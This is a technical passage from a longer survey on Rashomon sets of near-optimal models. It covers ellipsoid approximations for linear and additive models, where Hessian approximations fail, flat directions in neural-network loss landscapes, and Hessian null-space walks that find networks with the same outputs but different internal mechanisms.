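A proportional tolerance like the one TreeFARMS uses widens even more, because the best loss also rises. If we ignore the leaf penalty and the best error is 10%, a tolerance of a tenth of that is one percentage point. After 20% of the labels flip, the best error is 26% and the tolerance is 2.6 points, which corresponds to 4.3 points on the clean data.

Noise in the features has a different effect. Semenova and colleagues consider two equally common classes whose values on one feature follow bell curves with the same spread, and a rule that divides them at a threshold. They show numerically, but do not prove, that the range of near-optimal thresholds is narrowest when the two means are about two standard deviations apart. A short calculation supports this. If the means are s standard deviations apart, the curvature of the error at the best threshold is (s/2)φ(s/2), where φ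 is the height of the standard bell curve, and this is greatest at s = 2. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the range is about 0.6 standard deviations wide at s = 2. It widens to 0.9 at s = 0.5, where the classes overlap so much that no threshold separates them well, and to 1.3 at s = 5, where few cases lie in the gap between the classes and almost any threshold there is near-optimal.

Both very noisy problems and very easy ones can have large Rashomon sets. Semenova and colleagues expect many predictions of reoffending and loan default to be noisy, because these outcomes are the sum of many small random events and so may roughly follow overlapping bell curves. This is a plausibility argument rather than a measurement. Their plot of accuracy against the Rashomon ratio for 38 data sets shows large ratios at both high and low accuracy, so a large ratio alone is not a sign of bad data.

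## Ellipsoids for linear models, additive models and single minima

The coefficients of a linear model vary continuously, so its Rashomon set is usually infinite and no program can list all its members. But if the loss is squared error, a short formula describes the set exactly. Near a minimum of any other smooth loss, the same formula gives an approximation, which can be anywhere from very good to badly wrong.

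### The exact case

Let X be the table of inputs, with a row for each of n cases and a column for each of p variables, and let y be the list of outcomes. A linear model with coefficients β predicts Xβ. Write β̂ for the coefficients with the lowest mean squared error and r = y − Xβ̂ for the residuals, the errors that remain. Moving from β̂ to β̂ + δ changes the errors from r to r − Xδ, and their sum of squares becomes

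‖r − Xδ‖² = ‖r‖² − 2δᵀXᵀr + ‖Xδ‖².

The middle term is zero. If Xᵀr were not zero, changing some coefficient would lower the error, and β̂ would not be the best. Dividing by n leaves

L(β) − L(β̂) = (β − β̂)ᵀM(β − β̂), with M = XᵀX/n.

The Rashomon set is every β for which this excess loss is at most ε. A step of length t along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue m raises the loss by exactly mt². (M is half the Hessian, so m is half the curvature h.) The set is therefore an ellipsoid centred on β̂, with a semi-axis of length √(ε/m) along each eigenvector. Multiplying the volume of a ball of radius 1 by all these lengths gives

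V = π^(p/2) ε^(p/2) / (Γ(p/2 + 1) √det M),

where det M is the product of the eigenvalues and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

Semenova and colleagues prove this result for ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) extends it to additive regression, where each variable contributes a curve built from fixed pieces such as splines. The prediction is linear in the coefficients even when the curves bend, so the ellipsoid is still exact.

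M has to match the way the loss is scaled (I is the identity matrix):

| Loss | M |
| --- | --- |
| Sum of squared errors | XᵀX |
| Mean squared error | XᵀX/n |
| Sum of squared errors + C‖β‖² | XᵀX + C·I |
| Mean squared error + λ‖β‖² | XᵀX/n + λ·I |

With a penalty, β̂ minimises the penalised loss, and the tolerance applies to that loss too. A tolerance for the mean loss is easy to combine by mistake with a matrix for the summed loss. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) define a mean loss in *ElliCE*, a method for finding counterfactuals that hold across the set, but print the loss's matrix without the 1/n. With 1,000 cases and no penalty, this omission makes every semi-axis about 32 times too short.

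### Why the labels drop out

M doesn't involve y because the second derivative of squared error with respect to the prediction is always 2, however large the error. The labels y therefore determine the lowest loss and the centre of the ellipsoid, but at a fixed ε they don't affect its size or shape.

Semenova and colleagues note that in most model classes, by contrast, the volume does depend on the labels. *TPV* (2025), a paper on how changes in parameters affect predictions, gives a formula that helps explain the difference. For any model with squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first depends only on how strongly each prediction responds to each parameter. The second multiplies each residual by the second derivatives of the prediction, so it depends directly on the labels. In a linear model, those second derivatives are zero and the responses are the same everywhere. In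 a nonlinear model, the responses change from one minimum to another, so the labels also affect the Hessian indirectly.

Noisier labels still enlarge the set if the tolerance ε is a percentage of the lowest loss. With two coefficients, the set's area is proportional to ε, so doubling the lowest loss doubles the area.

### Two correlated predictors

Suppose two predictors, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.95. The best coefficients are 1.2 and 0.8, the lowest mean squared error is 1.00, and ε is 0.05. M has 1 on the diagonal and 0.95 off it. Its eigenvalues are 1.95, in the direction that raises both coefficients equally, and 0.05, in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. The ellipse has semi-axes √(0.05/1.95) = 0.16 and √(0.05/0.05) = 1.00, and its area is π × 0.16 × 1.00 = 0.50.

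Moving along the long axis again increases one predictor's weight while reducing the other's. The ends of the axis are at (1.91, 0.09), where the model almost ignores the second predictor, and (0.49, 1.51), where the second predictor has about three times the weight of the first. Both models have a mean squared error of 1.05. Moving the same distance from the centre in the steep direction, to (1.91, 1.51), raises the error to 2.95.

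If the predictors were uncorrelated, the set would be a circle of radius 0.22 and area 0.16. The correlation triples the area and stretches the set so that separate ranges for the coefficients are misleading. The range of coefficient j is β̂ⱼ ± √(ε(M⁻¹)ⱼⱼ), which gives 0.48 to 1.92 for the first coefficient and 0.08 to 1.52 for the second. The rectangle with those sides has an area of 2.05, and three quarters of it lies outside the Rashomon set. The two ranges alone don't show that a high value of one coefficient requires a low value of the other.

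The more coefficients a model has, the more strongly the ellipsoid's volume depends on the tolerance ε. Halving ε halves the volume when p is 2, but divides it by about 1,000 when p is 20. Among models drawn uniformly from a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, only about one in 1,000 therefore uses less than half the tolerance, and the average excess loss is pε/(p + 2), or 91% of the tolerance. Volume also depends on units. Measuring a height in centimetres instead of metres divides both its coefficient and the volume by 100, although the available functions are the same.

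### Sparse additive models

Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) point out in *CASHomon Sets* that efficient methods for constructing a Rashomon set exist for only a few model classes. One of these is the generalized additive model, which adds up one function per variable so that a user can plot each variable's effect. In *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) study a version for yes-or-no labels in which each function is a step function, with one coefficient for each bin of the variable's range. The log-odds of a "yes" are the intercept plus the coefficients of the bins that a case falls into.

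Their loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on squared coefficients, weighted by the share of cases in each bin, and a fixed penalty for every step between neighbouring bins, which keeps the step functions simple. The fixed penalty makes the loss jump when a step appears or disappears, so Zhong and colleagues first fix which neighbouring bins may differ, a choice they call the support set. The rest of the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate minima), so the Rashomon set for that support set is a convex region. They look for the largest ellipsoid that fits inside this region, which isn't exactly an ellipsoid itself because cross-entropy isn't quadratic.

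An ellipsoid with centre c contains every list of coefficients ω for which (ω − c)ᵀQ(ω − c) ≤ 1. The search for c and Q starts with c at the lowest-loss model and Q = H/(2ε), where H is the Hessian there. Gradient descent then adjusts both to minimise

det(Q)^(1/(2p)) + C × average of max(L(ω) − cut-off, 0).

The first term falls as the ellipsoid grows. The second is an average over points drawn from the ellipsoid, and it penalises those whose loss is above the cut-off. Zhong and colleagues set C at 500 and run 1,000 steps. Because the penalty is soft, a few models in the final ellipsoid may still be outside the Rashomon set.

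To draw a point uniformly, their program picks a random direction, sets the radius to the p-th root of a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the result along the ellipsoid's axes and adds the centre. (Anyone reimplementing this should note that if Q = VΛVᵀ, with eigenvectors in V and eigenvalues in Λ, the stretch is VΛ^(−1/2). The published pseudocode has Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, which generally gives a different ellipsoid.)

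### How good the fit is

Zhong and colleagues measure precision, the share of 10,000 points drawn from an ellipsoid that are near-optimal. They compare their optimised ellipsoid with the unadjusted Hessian ellipsoid, a sphere, and ellipsoids fitted around 2,000 models trained on resampled data, after rescaling all of these to the same volume. In their plots, the optimised ellipsoid has the highest precision on all four data sets and the Hessian ellipsoid comes second, sometimes closely when the tolerance is large. The ellipsoids fitted around resampled models do worse because those models are too similar to one another to show the shape of the set. Since rescaling removes differences in size, the comparison tests only the Hessian ellipsoid's shape and position.

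Precision doesn't show how much of the Rashomon set lies outside the ellipsoid. To assess this, Zhong and colleagues enlarge the ellipsoid until every point sampled on its surface is outside the set. The table gives this scaling ratio at a tolerance of 1% of the lowest loss, the time needed to fit the ellipsoid, and the average test accuracy of 1,000 models drawn from it.

| Data set | Cases | Fitting time | Scaling ratio | Accuracy of best model | Accuracy of drawn models, 1% tolerance | Accuracy of drawn models, 10% tolerance |
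| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 768 | 13 s | 1.079 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 75.5% |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 85 s | 1.087 | 69.6% | 68.3% | 64.9% |
| FICO | 10,459 | 119 s | 1.020 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| MIMIC-II (deaths in intensive care) | 24,508 | 390 s | 1.111 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

The small ratios don't show that the ellipsoid captures almost the whole set, as they conclude, because the ratio applies to every axis and so, with p coefficients, the volume grows by its p-th power. With 15 coefficients, about the number in their other COMPAS experiments, a ratio of 1.087 multiplies the volume by 3.5. With 35, as in some of their MIMIC-II experiments, a ratio of 1.111 multiplies it by 40. The true set lies somewhere between the fitted ellipsoid and the enlarged one, so the fitted one could contain well under half of the set's volume. It may still be a good enough source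 of varied models, but a claim that holds throughout the fitted ellipsoid could fail in the part of the set outside it.

The same issue affects their shortcut for other support sets. Merging two neighbouring bins forces their coefficients to be equal, which restricts the ellipsoid to a flat slice that is itself a smaller ellipsoid. The program finds this slice by adding up rows and columns of Q, typically in under a thousandth of a second, whereas fitting a new ellipsoid takes about 300 to 1,100 seconds. The slices are about as precise as newly fitted ellipsoids. Zhong and colleagues also describe the volumes as similar, but they again measure the ratio per axis. For FICO with 24 bins, that ratio averages 1.29, which means the newly fitted ellipsoid has roughly 450 times the volume of the slice. The slice can also be empty, as it was when they merged bins in the Diabetes data. In that case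 the ellipsoid contains no model with the merged bins, though the Rashomon set might.

The ellipsoid makes many searches fast. On the Diabetes data, the fitted curve for blood pressure jumps at about 60. To look for a model whose blood-pressure curve never rises, Zhong and colleagues minimise (ω − c)ᵀQ(ω − c) over all such models. If the minimum is below 1, the ellipsoid contains one. They found one in 0.04 seconds.

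In the MIMIC-II data, the curve for a measure of lung function drops suddenly at about 330. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 have the drop, while some of the others have a rise in the same place. The bin at the drop contains 0.012% of the cases, or about three patients. The curvature of the cross-entropy along a bin's coefficient and the penalty on that coefficient are both proportional to the bin's share of the cases, so the ellipsoid is extremely long along this bin's coefficient. The proportion of models with the drop, about 70%, measures volume in coefficient space, not the probability that the drop is real. Earlier work cited by Zhong and colleagues attributes the drop to filling in missing values with the average.

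### Any smooth loss near a minimum

The Hessian ellipsoid used as a starting point here is available for any smooth loss. At a minimum w* the slope is zero, so the second-order Taylor expansion is

L(w* + δ) ≈ L(w*) + ½δᵀHδ.

This is the exact formula for squared loss with H/2 in place of M, so the semi-axes are √(2ε/h). In logistic regression without a penalty, H is XᵀWX/n, where W is a diagonal matrix with an entry q(1 − q) for each case, and q is the fitted probability of a "yes". The labels now affect the shape of the ellipsoid, because they affect the fitted probabilities.

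*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* applies this to the last layer of an image classifier. With 200 classes and 10 prototypes per class, the layer has 400,000 weights, and its Hessian would take 640 gigabytes. (The paper's figure of 5.12 terabytes seems to count bits as bytes.) If each prototype can count only towards its own class, 2,000 weights remain and the Hessian takes 16 megabytes. To remove a prototype, the program keeps only the part of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. In one case, this roughly doubled the weight of another, fairly different prototype, a trade like the one in the two-predictor example. In a skin-cancer classifier, the program reported that no model in the ellipsoid gave a certain prototype zero weight. When the researchers removed it anyway, test accuracy fell from 70.4% to 57.9%. This is encouraging evidence for the approximation,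 but it is a single case and measures accuracy, whereas the ellipsoid's boundary is defined by the loss.

### Where the approximation fails

In a model that gives everybody the same probability of a "yes", the only parameter is the log-odds. If 5% of the labels are "yes", the loss is lowest at −2.94, where its curvature h is 0.0475. For a tolerance of 0.01, the quadratic approximation therefore allows a step of 0.65 either way. The actual excess loss is 0.0122 after the step up, to a probability of 9.1%, and 0.0083 after the step down, to 2.7%, because third-order terms shift the set towards lower log-odds. Zhong and colleagues adjust the centre of their ellipsoid as well as its axes, which can correct for part of such a shift.

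A model with two parameters shows how much worse the errors can be. Let it predict abx, as a neural network with one input and one linear hidden unit does, and let the right answer always be x, where x has mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is (ab − 1)², so with a tolerance of 0.01 the Rashomon set contains every pair with ab between 0.9 and 1.1. At the minimum a = b = 1, the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The predicted set is an infinite straight strip in which a + b is between 1.9 and 2.1. It differs from the real set in three ways:

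- **The flat axis has no end.** The strip includes a = 2, b = 0, where the real loss is 1, or 100 times the tolerance. Along the straight line through a = 1 + t, b = 1 − t the loss is t⁴, which a second-order expansion cannot detect.
- **The real set is curved.** It follows the line ab = 1 through (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), where the loss is zero, and leaves the strip almost at once.
- **There is a second piece.** At a = b = −1 the loss is also zero, but no path of near-optimal models connects this point to a = b = 1, because a and b would have to pass through zero.

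All of these low-loss pairs represent nearly the same function, because the function depends only on the product ab. In other models, separate minima may represent very different functions.

An infinitely long axis is correct for a linear model if two predictors are perfectly correlated. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) treats the loss as constant along directions with zero eigenvalues and measures volume only in the other d directions, where it grows as ε^(d/2). Semenova and colleagues drop the flat directions before fitting by replacing the variables with their main principal components, the combinations that vary most. Turbal and colleagues add a small multiple α of the identity matrix to a singular Hessian. No semi-axis can then be longer than √(2ε/α), but the length of the flattest axes depends on the choice of α rather than on the data. This matters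 most for neural networks, whose Hessians typically have many eigenvalues close to zero.

The ellipsoid can also fail if training stops too early. Suppose h is 0.001 along some axis and ε is 0.01, so the semi-axis is 4.5. A leftover slope of 0.002 in that direction changes the loss by 0.009 over this distance, which is nearly the whole tolerance.

Some discrete choices split the Rashomon set into separate pieces, even when each piece has a simple shape. In Breiman's five-variable regressions, each choice of variables with a low enough minimum loss has its own five-dimensional ellipsoid. Likewise, each ellipsoid from Zhong and colleagues covers one support set and its simplifications.

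### Checking the predicted boundary

The most direct test is to measure the real loss at points where the ellipsoid predicts an excess of exactly ε:

1. Confirm that the slope at w* is close to zero, and look for eigenvalues that are negative or close to zero. Handle any zero or negative ones separately, since the formula gives no boundary there.
2. Pick a direction d and go to w* + τd, where τ = √(2ε/(dᵀHd)).
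3. Compute the loss there, using the same data and penalties that define the Rashomon set.
4. Divide the excess loss by ε. A result of 1 means that the prediction is exact, a higher one that the ellipsoid extends too far in this direction, and a lower one that it stops too soon.

In the log-odds example, the results are 1.22 and 0.83. If the loss along some direction is 0.005t² + t⁴ and the tolerance is 0.01, the predicted boundary is at t = 1.41. The loss there is 4.01, which gives a result of 401, and the actual boundary is at t = 0.31. If many results are far from 1, the user can reduce the tolerance or search along each direction for the point where the loss crosses the cut-off.

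The quadratic approximation is most likely to fail at the ends of the ellipsoid's longest axes, so the user should test both ends of each of those axes individually. Randomly drawn test points can land far from them. Suppose a model has 100 parameters, with an eigenvalue of 1 in 99 directions and 0.0001 in the last. A direction drawn uniformly at random typically has a component of only a tenth along the last, flat axis, and the steep directions limit the step, so the test point gets about a thousandth of the way to the end of that axis. Drawing points on a unit sphere and stretching them into the ellipsoid is better, but typically gets only a tenth of the way.

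Even a perfect set of results applies only to the region around w*. In the two-parameter network, the check would reveal the straight strip but not the second piece at a = b = −1. Finding other pieces requires retraining from different starting points. If the loss is convex and the model class is not split by discrete choices, there are no other pieces.

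## Flat directions around a trained neural network

A linear model's Rashomon set is an ellipsoid around one best model, but a neural network with many weights usually has no single best setting of those weights. The settings that fit the training data perfectly can form a continuous surface, and the near-optimal region follows its bends. For example, the network that predicts abx, from the discussion of ellipsoids, has zero loss everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

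### The surface of perfect fits

Suppose a network has n parameters and one output, and trains on d examples with different inputs, where n > d. The loss is the sum of squared errors, and every prediction varies smoothly with the parameters, as it normally does when the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each hidden unit) is smooth. Cooper (2018) proves in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks* that the parameter settings with zero loss, if any exist, generically form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. "Generically" means that the result may require changing the labels, but only by an arbitrarily small amount.

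The proof treats each example as an equation. Let r(w) be the list of the network's errors on the d examples when its parameters are w. The loss is zero exactly where r(w) = 0, which is a system of d equations in n unknowns. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of r, with a row for each example and a column for each parameter. If J has rank d everywhere on the zero-loss set, each equation removes one dimension, so the set has dimension n − d.

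The rank of J can be too low in unlucky cases. If the model abx is fit to the single example x = 1, y = 0, the zero-loss set is ab = 0, a pair of lines that cross at the origin, where J is zero. Changing the label to 0.001 turns the lines into the smooth curve ab = 0.001. Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, guarantees that some tiny change to the labels always fixes the problem.

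At each point on the surface, the Hessian of the loss is 2JᵀJ, which has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero ones. Cooper also shows that the surface exists if the last hidden layer has at least d units and the activation function is smooth, zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The ReLU activation, max(z, 0), doesn't meet these conditions because it has a corner at zero, but a smoothed version does.

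For example, a network with one input, 20 hidden units of this kind and one output has 20 + 20 + 20 + 1 = 61 parameters. With 12 training examples, its zero-loss surface has 49 dimensions.

If the network has several outputs, each example supplies one equation per output, so the condition is harder to meet. For an image classifier with 22 million weights and 1,000 outputs, the ImageNet training set would supply about 1.28 billion equations, far more than the number of weights, so the theorem would not apply. The theorem also does not apply directly to cross-entropy, which never reaches zero at finite weights.

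A 49-dimensional surface has no volume in a 61-dimensional space. Any positive tolerance thickens it into a region with all 61 dimensions, because the loss is continuous and stays within the tolerance for some distance in every direction. Across the surface, the region is roughly a 12-dimensional ellipsoid with the usual semi-axes √(2ε/h). Halving ε therefore divides the volume around a given patch of surface by about 2⁶ = 64, whereas it would divide the volume of a 61-dimensional ellipsoid by about 1.5 billion. (The exponent here, d/2, is the simplest case of the learning coefficient.)

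### Flat directions that leave the function alone

The equations fix the network's outputs only at the training inputs, so moving along the surface may or may not change the outputs elsewhere. In the abx network, every point on the curve ab = 1 gives the same function. Suppose a second model predicts ax + bx² and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. Its zero-loss set is the line a + b = 1, which includes the functions x and x². At x = 2, these predict 2 and 4. Both models have one flat direction, but only the second can fit its training data perfectly with more than one function.

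Reordering the hidden units never changes the function. It produces separate copies of each solution rather than a flat direction, because two units can't be swapped gradually without changing the function along the way.

ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. For any positive a, ReLU(az) = a × ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the network's output unchanged. Every hidden unit can have its own a, which gives one flat direction per unit. Because a can be arbitrarily large, the near-optimal region extends to infinity in weight space unless the loss includes a penalty on large weights.

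Rescaling can change the measured sharpness of a minimum without changing the network's function. Suppose a network with one hidden unit predicts w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), where the inputs are positive with a mean square of 1 and the correct output is x. For positive w₁, the loss is the same as in the abx network, so the Hessian at w₁ = w₂ = 1 again has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Rescaling with a = 10 changes the weights to 10 and 0.1 and the eigenvalues to 200.02 and 0. The minimum becomes 50 times as sharp, and for a tolerance of 0.01 the semi-axis in the steep direction shrinks from 0.071 to 0.010. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues used such rescaling to argue that sharpness alone cannot explain why some networks generalise better than others.

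Rescaling can also change the number of nearly flat directions. Suppose the network has a third, unrelated parameter with a curvature of 1, and we call a direction flat if its curvature is below 1% of the largest. The third parameter's curvature is 25% of the largest before rescaling and 0.5% after, so its direction counts as flat only after rescaling. Only the number of exactly zero eigenvalues is the same at both points. Arjevani (2026) notes more generally, in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, that the exactly flat directions do not depend on how we measure distance in parameter space, while the rest of the spectrum does.

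### Flat directions that more data would not remove

In Cooper's theorem, the flat directions come from a shortage of data. Each new example removes one, and none are left once there are as many examples as parameters. Arjevani points out that this cannot fully explain flat directions, because trained networks still have a large cluster of Hessian eigenvalues near zero when examples outnumber parameters, and even when the loss is averaged over the whole population.

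Some of these remaining flat directions come from rescaling, but Arjevani shows there can be many more. A ReLU network with h inputs, two hidden layers of h units and one output has (2h + 1)(h + 1) parameters. Rescaling accounts for 2h flat directions. If all the weights and biases in the second hidden layer are positive, the total rises to h(h + 2).

The first hidden layer's outputs are never negative, so the second layer's ReLUs never switch off. The last two sets of weights therefore amount to a linear formula with h + 1 coefficients, although they contain h² + 2h + 1 parameters. This gives h² + h directions that don't change the network's output, and rescaling the first hidden layer adds another h. With h = 100, 10,200 of the 20,301 directions are flat, and ordinary rescaling accounts for only 200 of them. Arjevani also proves that the Hessian of the population loss has at least h(h +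 2) zero eigenvalues at a family of global minima for one regression problem.

This setting is special because in most trained networks a hidden unit is on for some inputs and off for others. Arjevani finds that these extra directions are no longer exactly flat if GELU, a smooth activation function, replaces ReLU. Still, half of this network's directions are flat and small steps along them don't change its function, so a count of flat directions can reveal little about a Rashomon set.

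### Walking through the near-optimal region

To find out whether flat directions lead to networks that work differently, someone has to follow them. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, developed a method for this, abbreviated HNC. It starts at a trained network, which serves as the reference model, and looks for others with the same outputs but different internal workings. It measures the change in outputs with the function-matching loss:

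L(w) = ½ × average of ‖f_w(x) − f_ref(x)‖²

The average is over a fixed collection of inputs, the probe set, and no labels are necessary.

Training loss is harder to use for this purpose because training normally leaves a small slope, whose effect adds up over many steps. The function-matching loss reaches its minimum of zero at the reference model, so its slope there is zero and its Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. Huang and colleagues compared the two losses on a small recurrent network by walking 300 steps in the flat direction that raised the training loss fastest. The walk based on training loss raised that loss about tenfold, while the walk based on function matching kept the training loss within 10% of its starting value.

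HNC repeats three operations:

1. It takes a small step in a random direction within the flat space. This is the space spanned by the Hessian's eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below a threshold, typically a tiny fraction of the largest eigenvalue.
2. It restores the function with a few steps of gradient descent on the function-matching loss. This corrects some of the error that the second-order approximation misses.
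3. It checks the loss. If the loss is above a ceiling, it undoes the step, shortens the next one and recomputes the flat space at the current weights. It also recomputes the flat space at regular intervals, because the flat directions turn as the weights change.

In the abx network, a walk from a = b = 1 starts along the direction that raises a and lowers b equally. Changing each weight by 0.1 leads to (1.1, 0.9), where ab is 0.99. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5 then moves the weights to (1.1045, 0.9055), where ab is 1.0001. The recomputed flat direction lowers b by less than it raises a, so the walk bends along the curve ab = 1.

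HNC can also steer towards networks with a chosen property, as long as the property has a gradient. It multiplies the gradient's component along each eigenvector by 1/(1 + h/μ), where h is the eigenvalue (the curvature in that direction) and μ is the threshold. This keeps 99% of the component when h is a hundredth of μ, and 1% when h is a hundred times μ. When Huang and colleagues left this filter out, the recurrent network stopped working properly within a few dozen steps, even though they kept the restoring steps.

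The method uses only products of the Hessian with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient. It therefore never has to store the Hessian itself, which would take up about two petabytes for a network with 22 million weights. For a network of that size, one step of the walk takes about a minute on a single H200 processor.

A network with a small function-matching loss makes nearly the same predictions as the reference model on the probe set, so HNC explores only the part of the Rashomon set where predictions hardly vary. To test looser constraints, Huang and colleagues ran three kinds of walk on an image classifier with a probe set of 512 images. The first held all 1,000 outputs for each image fixed, the second held the loss on each image fixed, and the third held only the average loss fixed. After equal changes in internal representation, networks from the first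 walk still gave the reference model's label to 99% of the probe images, compared with 89% for the second walk and 81% for the third. A Rashomon set restricts only the average loss, so it contains many networks that the standard version of HNC excludes.

### How many directions are flat

The recurrent network has 64 hidden units and 4,611 parameters, few enough to calculate all its eigenvalues exactly. At each step it receives a pulse of +1, −1 or 0 on each of three channels and must output the last non-zero pulse on each channel, so it has to store one of eight possible states.

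The participation ratio, (Σh)²/Σh², summarizes the spectrum and equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Huang and colleagues trained five of these networks and found an average ratio of about 23, so a few directions account for almost all the curvature. The other 4,588 eigenvalues decline smoothly over nine orders of magnitude with no gap, so the number of directions that count as flat depends on the threshold. The last column below gives √(2ε/h) at each threshold, with a tolerance of 0.01.

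| Threshold, as a share of the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions | Share of all 4,611 | Length of semi-axis at the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 37% | 135 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 80% | 13 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 96% | 1.3 |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99% | 0.4 |

A gap would be surprising here. A batch of 128 trials, each with 100 steps and three outputs, gives 38,400 equations, far more than the number of parameters, so Cooper's count gives no reason to expect exactly flat directions. The architecture does create 64 of them, because each hidden unit has two biases that affect the network only through their sum, and raising one while lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output unchanged. The other flat directions in the table are probably only approximately flat, and their relevance to a Rashomon set depends on the stated tolerance.

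Huang and colleagues also found that wider networks had a larger share of flat directions, and that networks trained on harder tasks, with more classes, had a smaller share. They trained 75 convolutional networks of five widths to sort images into between 7 and 100 classes, and stopped training each one when it fitted its training data perfectly. They counted a direction as flat if a step along it of 1% of the length of the weight vector raised the function-matching loss by at most 0.05.

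Counting equations predicts much of this trend. The probe set had 512 images, each giving one equation per class, so a task with 7 classes had 3,584 equations and one with 100 classes had 51,200. For the narrowest networks, this count guarantees that at least 95% of directions are exactly flat with 7 classes, but only 37% with 100. For the widest networks, it guarantees at least 98% even with 100 classes. The result may therefore reflect the number of outputs as much as the difficulty of the task.

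The second measure was the curvature along the directions the walks followed, divided by the number of images and classes. It rose with the number of classes and fell with width. Huang and colleagues conclude that the landscape around a minimum becomes stiffer on harder tasks. The division removes the direct effect of having more outputs, but the trends in the two measures are not independent, because a walk with fewer exactly flat directions must rely more on slightly curved ones.

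### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

After ordinary training, the recurrent network stored each of the eight memory states in its own stable fixed point, a pattern of activity that persists without input. After an unsteered HNC walk, the network no longer had these fixed points. Its activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, mostly in directions that do not affect the output, so the output stayed constant. Steered walks changed the number of fixed points. All these networks still solved the task with an accuracy above 99.9%.

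This is strong evidence that an explanation of a network's internal mechanism can be wrong for a near-optimal neighbour. The original network stores memories at fixed points, but this does not follow from the task or from the network's outputs. The networks also behaved differently in unfamiliar conditions. One was less able to recover when Huang and colleagues disturbed its hidden activity, and another gradually lost its memory during long periods without input.

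Retraining would not have revealed this variety. Independently trained networks had internal representations close to that of the original, while those of the steered networks were several times farther away. In weight space, however, the steered networks were closer to the original than the independently trained ones were. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the steered networks for 8,000 steps, the networks did not return to the original solution. So the alternatives are stable under training, although training from random weights rarely if ever reaches them.

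Huang and colleagues also steered one network towards having as many removable hidden units as possible. They could then delete 53 of its 64 units, which removed about 95% of its parameters, and the network still got every output right.

The larger test used a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. It had 22 million weights and was trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The probe set was 512 photographs from another collection. These give 512,000 equations, so about 98% of directions are exactly flat on the probe set. The main question is whether they are also flat on other images.

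Huang and colleagues compared representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. They steered the walk to reduce the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the original. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet, which the walk did not use, fell by less than one percentage point. But by CKA, the new network was less similar to the original than seven other trained models were, and less similar than a transformer with random weights was.

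When Huang and colleagues added random noise to the weights until accuracy had fallen by the same amount, CKA stayed above 0.98, so damage to the network doesn't explain the low score. The new network also tended to make mistakes on the same images as the original, about as much as networks made by repeating the last stage of training with a different random seed. But the two networks gave the same label less often on drawings and sketches than on ordinary photographs. In similar walks steered by a different score, larger probe sets preserved accuracy better but made the walks take proportionally longer.

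The low CKA is harder to interpret. A network that still classifies almost as well as the original must have kept most of the relevant information, whereas a random network has learned nothing, so it is odd that the random network scores as more similar to the original. CKA can be low even when a layer loses no information. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and we add an eleventh, unrelated feature with a standard deviation of 10. The most common form of CKA between the old layer and the new one is √(10/(10 + 10⁴)), or about 0.03. All ten original features remain, and the next layer can ignore the eleventh. Steering along flat directions might produce changes of this kind, because the constraint does not limit activity that has no effect on the output.

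Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a score based on which images are each other's nearest neighbours. The new networks were again less similar to the original than any other trained model, but this time they were more similar than a random one, and they lost more accuracy. The choice of score also affects how far a network seems to have moved, since networks steered by the nearest-neighbour score looked close to the original by CKA. An unrelated high-variance feature would disturb nearest neighbours too, so the second score does not rule out such a feature as the cause of the low similarity. The evidence from the recurrent network is more convincing because the disappearance of its fixed points does not depend on a similarity score.

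Another walk instead raised the average CKA between this transformer and a larger one from 0.78 to 0.96, while the smaller transformer kept 96% of its predictions on the probe images. Because CKA can rise or fall a lot while the outputs hardly change, the CKA between two trained networks is weak evidence about what a task requires.

The same problem affects claims about how closely a network resembles the brain. Brain-Score rates a vision model by how well its internal features predict recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. Huang and colleagues steered one transformer's score up and down while keeping its outputs nearly fixed. On the images and recording sites used for steering, the score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a wider spread than the 0.075 between the trained models they compared. On images and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread between models but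 still large enough to change a ranking. Huang and colleagues also applied HNC to reinforcement learning and found policies that earned a similar proxy reward to the original but behaved differently.

HNC searches only the region around its starting point. In a test with ten separately trained recurrent networks, no walk ended up closer in weight space to another starting network than to its own. To search more widely, Huang and colleagues alternated HNC with training from random weights, during which they penalized dynamics similar to those of any network already found. This produced a chain of eight networks. Each network's dynamics differed more from those of every earlier network in the chain than the dynamics of two ordinary training runs differ from each other. Loss stayed low throughout each HNC walk, but each retraining started from random weights, so the chain cannot show whether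 the networks belong to one connected low-loss region or to several.

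## Whether the good solutions of a neural network are connected

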